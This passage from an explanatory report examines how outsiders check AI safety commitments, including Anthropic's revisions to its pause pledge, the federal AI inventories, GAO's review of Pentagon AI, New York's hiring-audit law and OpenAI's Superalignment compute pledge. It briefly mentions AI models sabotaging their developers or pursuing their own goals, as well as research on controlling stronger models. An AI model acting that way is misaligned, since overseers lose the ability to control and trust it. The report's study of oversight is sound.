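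Even if these checkers' scores correlated perfectly across many companies, the agreement could partly reflect how much each company publishes, since all the checkers rely heavily on company documents. A stronger test would compare the scores with evidence that companies do not control, such as inspections of their internal test records.

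## When the commitment or the record changes

Compliance means that conduct matches a written commitment, so a checker has to know which version to use. Companies revise their safety frameworks, presidents rescind orders, and agencies replace last year's inventory with a new one. Two checkers can agree on everything a company did and still disagree about whether it kept its commitment, because they are reading different versions.

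### Three baselines

A checker can compare conduct with the commitment as first made, as it stood when the action took place, or as it stands now.

Suppose that in 2024 a company promised to pause if one of its models crossed a danger threshold before certain security measures were ready. In March 2026 it revised the promise, so that it would pause only if its main rivals did too. In June no rival had paused, and the company released a model that had crossed the threshold, without the security measures. In October it revised its policy again to require an outside review before any such release, but nobody outside the company had reviewed the June model.

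| Baseline | Result for the June release | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| As first made (2024) | Broken | Did the company do what it originally promised? |
| In force at the time (March 2026) | Kept | Did the company follow its own rules? |
| As it stands now (October 2026) | Not met | Would the release be acceptable under today's rules? |

A checker should judge compliance against the text in force at the time of the conduct, because a company can't follow a rule that doesn't exist yet. Using only that text rewards a company for revising a promise shortly before breaking it, so the checker should also report the result for the original text. The current text is usually the easiest to find, but it is a poor basis for judging past conduct.

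Assessors also need to date the action carefully. If the 2024 promise covered training as well as release, and the model crossed the threshold during training in February 2026, the company broke its promise a month before revising it. Outsiders would rarely know, because companies announce their releases but seldom say when a model in training passed a threshold.

### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

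Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety procedures those models required. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that this commitment was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

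The table compares that wording with versions 2.2 (2025), 3.0 (2026, a rewrite), and 3.4 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | How rivals affect this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models | Rivals' dangerous models do not justify a lower safety level |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | During training, if a model needed stronger security that was not ready | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
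| 3.0 (February 2026) | For "highly capable" models, in two situations | Anthropic must have a clear lead, or all relevant rivals must have strong safety measures |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | In the same two situations; otherwise it "would strongly consider pausing" | As in 3.0 |

The exception for rivals was already in a footnote before the 2026 rewrite, but the rewrite reversed the default. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause unless it decided to lower its safeguards, in which case it also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0, it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. If Anthropic is level with a competitor whose safeguards are weak, neither situation applies, so the policy does not require a delay.

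The trigger also changed. In version 3.0, a highly capable model was one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. By version 3.4, Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. It added that AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes would not count. The two commitments to delay kept the same wording throughout, so a checker who compared only those passages would have missed the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A model that fell below a threshold in two successive reports may therefore have been judged by different criteria each time.

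#### Anthropic's reasons

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this doesn't establish that they would help someone make a weapon. Longer laboratory studies take so much time that more powerful models are available when they finish. It added that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

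The policy gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic also considered defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Withdrawing the promise was better for outside checkers too, because they can see the withdrawal, whereas under a weaker definition the company could have had a perfect compliance record.

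The timing of the rewrite invites suspicion because two weeks earlier, on February 10, Anthropic (2026) determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, one of the old thresholds, but said this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing that threshold, however, would not necessarily have forced a pause. Anthropic would have needed a level of security that it said it had introduced in May 2025, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On February 10 it also published a report on a closely related risk, sabotage by the model.

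Anthropic had never fully specified the safeguards for the higher thresholds. A checker who applies the 2023 promise to a model at one of those thresholds has no definite standard to test against, so the result is "unverified" rather than "broken".

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had halted the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. If Anthropic believed that one of the two situations in the policy applied, it was complying with the policy by pausing. Otherwise, it was being more cautious than the policy required. Either way, halting general release is narrower than the 2023 pledge, which also covered making models more capable.

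### Legitimate learning or breach

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or eliminating commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The charge covers both adding an exception for reckless rivals, which weakens a pledge, and deleting the pledge altogether. Determining which a company did requires comparing versions of its commitment, as in the comparison above for Anthropic.

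Observers also disagree about whether Anthropic broke its commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

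*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by an Anthropic employee, defends the change. Its author points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. That is one person's recollection, though it fits what Anthropic told the British government.

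When Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said that "course correction will almost certainly be necessary". That warning allows for revisions, but not every revision is an improvement. A revision is legitimate learning if new evidence about the danger or the safeguard shows that the old rule was wrong, and the company changes the rule openly before the rule requires it to act. It is closer to a breach if the danger is unchanged and keeping the promise has merely become more burdensome. A revision also doesn't excuse the company for a requirement it has already missed.

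Anthropic's earlier revisions show how these tests work:

- **October 2024.** Anthropic had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. It disclosed this and extended the limit to six months, arguing that the short interval led to rushed tests. The new rule may well be better, but the late tests still breached the old one, if only slightly.
- **March 2025.** Anthropic dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one. About two months later, it applied its third-level safeguards for the first time. It had by then described some more dangerous capabilities, but it left the details of the matching safeguards for later. It had therefore done part of what it originally promised.
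- **May 2025.** Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third-level security had to withstand, in the same month that it introduced the safeguards. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger. This is a claim about risk that experts can examine, but the timing is a reason to ask for analysis written before the deadline approached.

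The February 2026 rewrite rests more on evidence that pausing alone would be costly or ineffective than on evidence that pausing was unnecessary. Anthropic had reserved the right to make the change and did so publicly, so the rewrite did not breach the text in force. But it ended a promise to pause by default, whose only exception was for reckless rivals, and outsiders had reason to take that promise seriously. A tracker could record the promise as "withdrawn", with the date and the stated reason. Marking it "kept" would give Anthropic credit for a promise that was never tested, and deleting the row would hide the change.

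Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so outsiders had no time to object beforehand. A waiting period of a month or two would give them that time and make it harder to change a rule just before a release.

### Changes to government commitments

The White House changed the scope of its voluntary commitments within two months. As Wang and colleagues document, the July 2023 text covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. The September text, which eight more companies signed, covered models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one.

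Suppose the industry's best model scores 80 on some test and a company's best scores 60. If the company builds a model that scores 70, the September text covers it but the July text does not. Under the July text, a company that stayed behind the leaders would never have to arrange an outside test.

However, the September text is not stricter in every case. If "current" in the July text means the frontier as it stood that month, the July text would cover a small 2024 model that beat GPT-4 even if its developer already had a stronger model, while the September text would not. A checker therefore has to state which scope applies to each company and how to read "current".

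The commitments were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues note that the government did not revoke the commitments when it rescinded Biden's executive order. It is less clear whether a state law, such as California's on safety frameworks, would end the commitments it covers.

#### What rescission does to a compliance rate

When a president rescinds an order, agencies no longer have to obey it, but they may already have missed some of its deadlines. Suppose an order contains 100 requirements. By the day of rescission, agencies have met 60, missed 20 and still have time to meet the other 20. They have met 60 percent of all the requirements and 75 percent of those that fell due while the order was in force (60 of 80). A rate based on the requirements still in force after rescission can't be calculated, because none remain.

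Executive Order 14110 was rescinded in January 2025, after almost all its deadlines had passed, so the rescission excuses few missed deadlines. An agency that failed to deliver a report due in July 2024, for example, missed a deadline that was in force at the time. The rescission also ended the order's continuing duties, so a checker should judge those only up to that date.

The practical effect on evidence is greater, because agencies lost most of their reason to publish proof of what they had done. Many requirements that were unverified in January 2025 will therefore probably stay unverified.

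OMB created a different problem when it replaced memo M-24-10 with M-25-21, because agencies still had to have safeguards, but under new definitions and a new deadline. The new memo merged two categories, AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety, into one called "high-impact". An agency with an unfinished safeguard in the summer of 2025 could point out that it now had until April 2026. Someone checking against only the current memo would not see how long the agency had already had to prepare.

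### Rewritten inventories

The new memo also changed what agencies had to report. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) examined how agencies' accounts of the same AI uses changed across three years. A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped and written over, leaving traces of the earlier text.

The inventories grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, while the number of fields rose from 10 to 62 and then fell to 36. Because the 2024 file had no identification numbers, the researchers first linked entries with matching titles. They then scored the remaining pairs on the similarity of their titles, descriptions and offices, and used an algorithm to propose the best match for each entry. One researcher reviewed the most similar pairs and accepted, for example, "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" as a match for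 "Taxpayer 90". The process produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, but found only 150 uses in all three years.

#### Questions removed or reworded

The 2025 form no longer included questions about whether an AI system could act without direct human involvement or whether its documentation was available for review. In 2024, agencies had reported complete documentation for only 17 percent of entries, and the 2025 inventory doesn't show whether that share has improved.

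OMB also moved questions about common commercial AI from individual entries to the consolidated list, where each agency answers once per task. The share of agencies that reported using such tools to summarise long reports rose from 39 to 87 percent. Some of this increase is probably real growth, but the new format also made it easier to report use.

How an agency classified a system determined which other questions it had to answer. Of 272 matched uses that agencies classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 (16 percent) were no longer in the top category in 2025. Brookings matched the inventories separately, and its figures give almost the same share, 15 percent, which suggests the result does not depend on one team's matching. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 straight to "not high-impact", a change for which the form required no written justification, and gave no reason for 18 of them.

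#### Answers overwritten

To separate changes in the rules from changes in the answers, Das and colleagues compared only uses for which an agency had to answer the question in both years. The Departments of Justice and Veterans Affairs account for most of the changes.

| Question | Uses compared | Answers gained | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data does the AI use? | 548 | 140 (105 at Justice) | 46 (34 at Veterans Affairs) |
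| Does it use personally identifiable information? | 485 | 102 (100 at Justice) | 90 (76 at Veterans Affairs) |
| Does it have a security authorisation? | 548 | 110 (105 at Justice) | 89 (84 at Veterans Affairs) |

A government-wide trend in these answers would therefore mostly reflect how two departments filled in the form. Only 26 uses met the condition for comparing impact assessments, too few to show whether safeguards improved across the government.

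Individual entries lost useful detail. In 2024, Veterans Affairs listed the medical and social data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score and named race, sex and age among the factors. In 2025 it left those fields blank. The entry for Hurricane Score, an immigration tool that ICE later retired, had described a way to contest an outcome. A year later, the Department of Homeland Security wrote in the entry that the law precluded appeals. It did not explain the change, so readers cannot tell whether the procedure changed or the earlier answer was wrong.

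The study relies on what agencies wrote, not on what they did, and its matching may have missed heavily renamed systems. But it identifies four reasons why an answer might disappear: OMB removed the question, the agency reclassified the system, the agency left the field blank, or the system changed. Only the last is a change in how the government uses AI, and the latest inventory looks the same in all four cases.

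### Keeping a usable history

Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove old documents from their websites, so the simplest remedy is to save a complete, dated copy of each one. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, warns in its entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* that the plain-text version may omit footnotes and tables. Without footnotes, a copy of version 2.2 would leave out Anthropic's exception for rivals.

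Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for several versions of its policy, but in May 2026 its policy page listed none for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. Software would mark almost every line of such a rewrite as changed, so a checker who has saved both texts will learn more by matching the parts of each promise: what triggers it, what the company must do, what exceptions apply and how the policy defines its terms.

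A change log shows readers where a policy has changed, but whoever writes the log decides how to describe each change. In April 2026, Anthropic said on its website that two edits did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the log inside the policy, it gave largely the same account but added that the new definition of the AI research threshold involved "some substantive changes".

A good log also preserves the original wording. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of becoming at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as the participants in its bug bounty. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original text and the January 2027 target beside Anthropic's statement that it met the goal in October. Readers still have to trust Anthropic's assessment, but they can check that it did not lower the target first.

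For the federal inventories, Das and colleagues recommend permanent identification numbers, with links between entries that agencies rename, merge or split. They want the entry for a reclassified system to state the old and new categories, the evidence, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed. They also want public files to distinguish a blank answer from one that is pending, legally withheld or no longer required.

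Numbering would also work for company promises. If Anthropic's pause pledge had kept the same number since 2023, a tracker could list every version of the wording under that number with its dates, and a reader could look up which version applied on the day a model was released.

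## Evidence from inside: audits, insiders and legal powers

Public documents contain only what an agency or company chose to publish. Someone with inside access can ask staff whether a committee ever met, read an unpublished budget, or phone a complaints line to see where the call goes. Some checkers can also compel an organisation to hand over evidence. But people with access can still reach wrong conclusions, because officials may not know what is happening in their own projects, and an auditor who can examine only a few systems may pick unusual ones.

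### Government auditors at the Defense Department

The Department of Defense does not have to publish an AI inventory, so outsiders know little about its AI systems. In October 2026, GAO reported on how the department was carrying out "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and added six priority areas, called tenets, in 2021. A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to offices across the department.

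Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed 10 of the department's components (its military services and defence agencies) about one AI use each. These uses included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. The table shows the main answers, as reported in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Subject | Answers from the 10 components |
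|---|---|
| Requirements for the system that match the tenets | Four said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set one up in their guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

At least two components therefore had an oversight body on paper, or had begun to form one, but had not started any oversight activities. Some of the other answers are harder to interpret. As with the Energy Department's answer of "None" in its AI plan, an office that identified no operational risks may never have looked for any. The three "don't know" answers about monitoring should count as unverified, because another office may have had a plan. But GAO asked the components themselves, so their uncertainty is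 more informative than a missing web page.

#### What 10 cases can show

The survey shows that these gaps exist, but GAO cautioned that the cases cannot show how widely its findings apply. Officials counted 378 AI uses across the department in February 2026 and thought the true total was probably higher. The four systems with no matching requirements make up about 1 percent of the 378, and the survey does not show how many of the rest also lack them.

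Even in a random sample of 10, a result of four would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With one case per component, the survey also can't show whether a component treats its other systems the same way. A few exceptions are enough to support the headline of an NPR story by Eisner (2026), *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, but not a claim that 40 percent of Pentagon AI doesn't follow the guidelines.

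The survey answers also predate a January 2026 strategy in which the department prioritized adopting AI quickly, so they cannot show whether safeguards have improved or weakened since then.

#### A council that stopped meeting

In interviews with GAO, officials acknowledged that the Responsible AI Working Council, which has coordinated this work since May 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). They blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said they had faced problems in those months that collaboration would have helped with. The Joint Staff, for example, had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan.

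A tracker that recorded only whether the department had a coordinating council would have shown one throughout. The officials' account is fairly reliable because they were admitting their own lapse, and people outside the office described its effects. In this case interviews showed that a council had not met, while in GAO's 2024 review of 13 requirements of Biden's order they helped confirm that councils had met.

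Internal records supplied figures that outsiders could not have compiled. In April 2026, the Pentagon's AI oversight office listed 29 of its 64 lines of effort as unfinished, so at most 35, or 55 percent, were complete. That figure depends on the office's own judgement of what counts as finished. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office had also filled just three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026.

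Even GAO's access to a defence department has limits. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) recommended that the department and GAO agree on procedures for requests involving highly sensitive information. Without such procedures, an audit could end up covering the systems that are easiest to discuss.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed, but GAO still lists both recommendations as open. In July 2026, the department had 1,567 open GAO recommendations, 53 of which GAO considered priorities, according to Legis1. The number of priority recommendations had fallen by 26 from 79 the previous year, but the department had implemented only 17 of the 79. GAO removed the priority label from another 16 and added seven new ones, so anyone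 who compared only the two totals would overestimate how much the department had done.

### Re-checking New York City's checks on hiring tools

An auditor can also repeat another checker's work. New York State's Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, did this with Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use such tools to hire or promote people must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

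The bias auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a bad result and still comply.

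The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would have to publish an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, much as federal agencies decide whether AI is a "principal basis" for a decision.

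#### What outsiders could count

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023, searching as a job seeker would and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After removing false matches and contacting employers, the researchers counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5 percent) had posted an audit.

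The study could not determine whether the other 95 percent broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might have broken the law, but it might also not use a covered tool, have decided that the law did not apply, or have hidden the report somewhere the students did not look. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that investigators cannot tell whether missing evidence is a violation because they do not know who has to comply.

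The bounds used for unverified requirements put the compliance rate for posting an audit between 5 percent, if all 267 employers used covered tools, and 100 percent, if only the 14 that posted audits did. These bounds hold only if the students missed no audits and the law covered all 14 employers, but at least one employer posted a report while denying that its tool was covered.

The 5 percent figure may also overstate the rate among employers in general. The researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers from a pilot study, which had found 14 employers with published audits. They sampled about three-quarters of the list, so they would expect to include about 11 of those 14. The rest of the list came mainly from companies that hire Cornell students, so the study provides little evidence about jobs such as warehouse or restaurant work.

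Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Only 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them and two supplied audits. The replies explain why some audits were not found, but the researchers had no power to check the 23 companies' claims by inspecting their hiring systems.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who conduct these bias audits. As *Null Compliance* recounts, several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it, which a website search could not have revealed. Interviewees also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. Employers with good results were probably more willing to publish, so the public audits are a poor guide to hiring tools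 as a whole.

Later searches found more audits, but not many. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 44 published reports covering 116 bias audits and found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

#### One problem or 17

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's AI hiring law, reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. In December 2025, the state Comptroller published an audit of the department's work. State auditors had examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

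| Checker | Companies | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Null Compliance* | 391 employers, most with no posted audit | Employers' websites and job pages | 18 with audits, 13 with notices |
| City department | 32 with published audits | The published audits | 1 case of non-compliance |
| State Comptroller | The same 32 | The published audits and the department's review of them | At least 17 potential violations |

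The state auditors reached a different result from the city's by checking more of the law's requirements, and checking them more carefully, without needing secret evidence about the companies. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. City staff had not used their own department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped them judge the statistics. Access mattered because it let the Comptroller find out why the city's count was so low.

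If each of the 17 potential issues belonged to a different company, about half of the 32 companies would have a problem. But one poor audit could account for several issues, so the true share could be much smaller. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations, and the city department declined to commit to investigating them fully. The two counts therefore do not show that violations were 17 times as common as the city thought.

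Both reviews also started from companies that had already published something. The 32 came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the re-check could reveal faulty audits but not employers that used a covered tool and posted nothing. The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. When the Comptroller's staff tested that system by calling the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, one caller was told to complain to the employer, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

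The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. But it would have received few complaints no matter how many employers broke the law. *Null Compliance* had said the law gave the department no power to start its own investigations, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. The city agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it refused to look for violations that no one had complained about.

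Someone will also have to check whether the city keeps those promises. In a separate follow-up on the city's own use of AI, the Comptroller found that officials had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations and still had no complete inventory of AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### Insiders and OpenAI's computing pledge

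No public auditor had the job of checking whether OpenAI did what it promised in 2023, so evidence about one of its most specific promises came from its own staff. That July, the company set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power needed to train and test large models.

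The company disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported the accounts of about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team never received anything close to 20 percent, either in the company's quarterly budgets or through requests for extra capacity between budgets, which senior managers routinely turned down. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

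#### Why a scorecard would have missed it

To check the pledge, an outsider would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much the team received each quarter and which other projects counted towards the pledge. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such figures private, and the pledge did not require OpenAI to publish them.

The public evidence looked encouraging. The team had well-known leaders, and in December 2023 it published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. A scorecard could reasonably have marked the pledge as "in progress". The pledge was separate from the eight White House commitments, so it would not have affected OpenAI's score in Wang and colleagues' study.

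Even full access to the budgets might not have settled whether OpenAI broke its commitment. One of Kahn's sources said the company never explained how to calculate the 20 percent, and the source described several possible readings. Tech Brew reported that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. The table applies that figure to each reading.

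| Reading of the pledge | Share due in the first year | Result if the team got 1 to 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent in each of four years | 20 percent | Broken |
| 5 percent in each of four years | 5 percent | Broken |
| 1 or 2 percent a year at first, then most of it in the fourth year | 1 or 2 percent | Not yet broken |

On the last reading, OpenAI would have until July 2027 to deliver, and it could argue that it had promised the computing power to a research problem rather than to one team. But if it had planned to deliver most of the computing power later, it would have had little reason to close the team after ten months without saying who would use it. There is strong evidence that the team got much less than it had been led to expect, but weaker evidence that OpenAI breached its promise, because the promise was not precisely defined.

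#### How far to trust anonymous sources

Kahn's sources knew first-hand what the team had requested and were well placed to know that managers had refused. They were less able to calculate the team's share of the company's computing power, unless they also knew the total. An insider's statement that "we asked for more and they said no" therefore deserves more trust than an insider's exact figure for that share.

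The half-dozen sources may not be independent, since they worked with the same team and could share a grievance or repeat the same office rumour. OODA Loop relayed a similar account from a member of the team, but readers cannot tell whether that person was also one of Kahn's sources. Kahn's sources agreed on the main point but differed on timing. Some thought the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. That disagreement makes it less likely that they had coordinated their accounts.

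Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, supported part of the account under his own name. After resigning, he wrote that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which confirms a shortage but not its size.

The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, former staff who criticised the company could lose their shares, though Altman said it had never enforced that clause and would change it. If staff could lose much of their wealth by speaking out, their silence is poor evidence that a company is keeping its promises.

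A careful checker could record the pledge as "probably not delivered, on insiders' evidence" and list the evidence that would change that verdict, such as the quarterly allocations. OpenAI could have released the allocations if they contradicted the reports.

### Private reviews of safety frameworks

A company can also have an independent firm check whether it follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how these compliance reviews could work. It distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way a company applies it are good enough to control the risks. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

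The reviewer's access determines what such a review can establish. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Homewood and colleagues describe four kinds of information, each of which would answer a different question about that promise:

- **Structural information**, such as an organisation chart, would show whether the company has a testing team.
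- **Procedural information**, such as internal reports, would show what tests the team recorded and when.
- **Operational information**, such as staff interviews, would help show whether managers waited for the results.
- **Technical information**, such as system logs, could show whether the team tested the same version that the company released.

The reviewer also needs a standard to apply. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating the framework into a list of controls that the reviewer can mark as present or absent. For the testing promise, one control might be a signed report dated before each release. But some sentences can't become controls until someone decides what they require. For example, Anthropic's framework stated that the company "may" ask outside experts for advice before certain decisions, so the company would still comply if it asked no one.

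The paper sets out three levels of review that a company could choose.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A full list of controls |
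| Public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company is not complying | No delay to its plans | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until key areas comply |

The minimalist version could become another form of nominal compliance. An accounting firm with little knowledge of advanced AI could read the company's policies and organisation charts, and the company could then announce that it had been independently reviewed. The public would not learn whether it had passed. Homewood and colleagues include this option partly because smaller companies may struggle to find the money and staff time for fuller reviews. But the announcement would give outsiders almost no information beyond what the company had already published.

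#### Payment, secrecy and candour

The company would normally choose and pay the reviewer. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers may be too lenient because they want to keep a large client or sell it other services. Concern for its reputation gives a reviewer a reason to be strict, but only if outsiders eventually find out when it was wrong, which is less likely when the company keeps the report private. Homewood and colleagues name METR as a possible reviewer, and one of them works there. METR's experience of testing models makes it better informed but also ties it more closely to the companies.

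A reviewer with more access could leak information about how the company protects its models. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by logging which files a reviewer opens or by keeping documents in a secure room, and either precaution would still allow the reviewer to publish a conclusion.

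Staff may also hold back in interviews if they fear retaliation, worry about breaching confidentiality agreements or expect a delayed release to reduce the value of their shares. The OpenAI case suggests that these concerns are realistic. Private interviews and whistleblower protection would help, as would asking for records that do not depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

#### What reviews have produced

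Some of the most detailed evidence of a company falling short of its framework came from the company itself. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It also admitted two less visible faults, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) reproduces the admission. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one subject area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin that its earlier policy required.

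These faults could matter more than the delay, because a test that does not draw out a model's full abilities can make the model look safer than it is. An outsider might have noticed that the tests were late, but only someone who knew how staff ran them could have found the other problems. The disclosure is credible because it was unflattering, but it does not show whether Anthropic found or reported everything an independent reviewer would have.

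In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It still depends on the company it reviews for access. The review was closer to an adequacy review than a compliance review, because METR assessed Anthropic's argument about risk rather than whether the company had followed each part of its policy.

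Anthropic has since added outside reviews to its policy, but only for certain cases. Williams and Freund explain that under version 3.0, an independent third party reviews a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the report. These are the cases in which the public can see least. But Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply, and Williams and Freund describe the first as a very high bar. The current version, 3.4, has rules on how Anthropic selects reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews contain.

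### Legal duties in California and the European Union

Unlike a private reviewer, a regulator with legal powers does not have to stop reviewing a company that withdraws its invitation. Both California and the EU have given officials powers over promises that companies once made voluntarily.

#### California's SB 53

California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

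This lets a court examine statements in a company's policy. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company is following its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that exaggerates its tests now risks a penalty as well as embarrassment.

The company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer with a vague framework faces less legal risk than one with specific commitments, so the number of violations would be a poor measure of which company is safer. A $1 million penalty is also small for a company with billions in revenue, though a public lawsuit could harm it much more in other ways.

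SB 53 does not require an independent audit. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it does not have to use any. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

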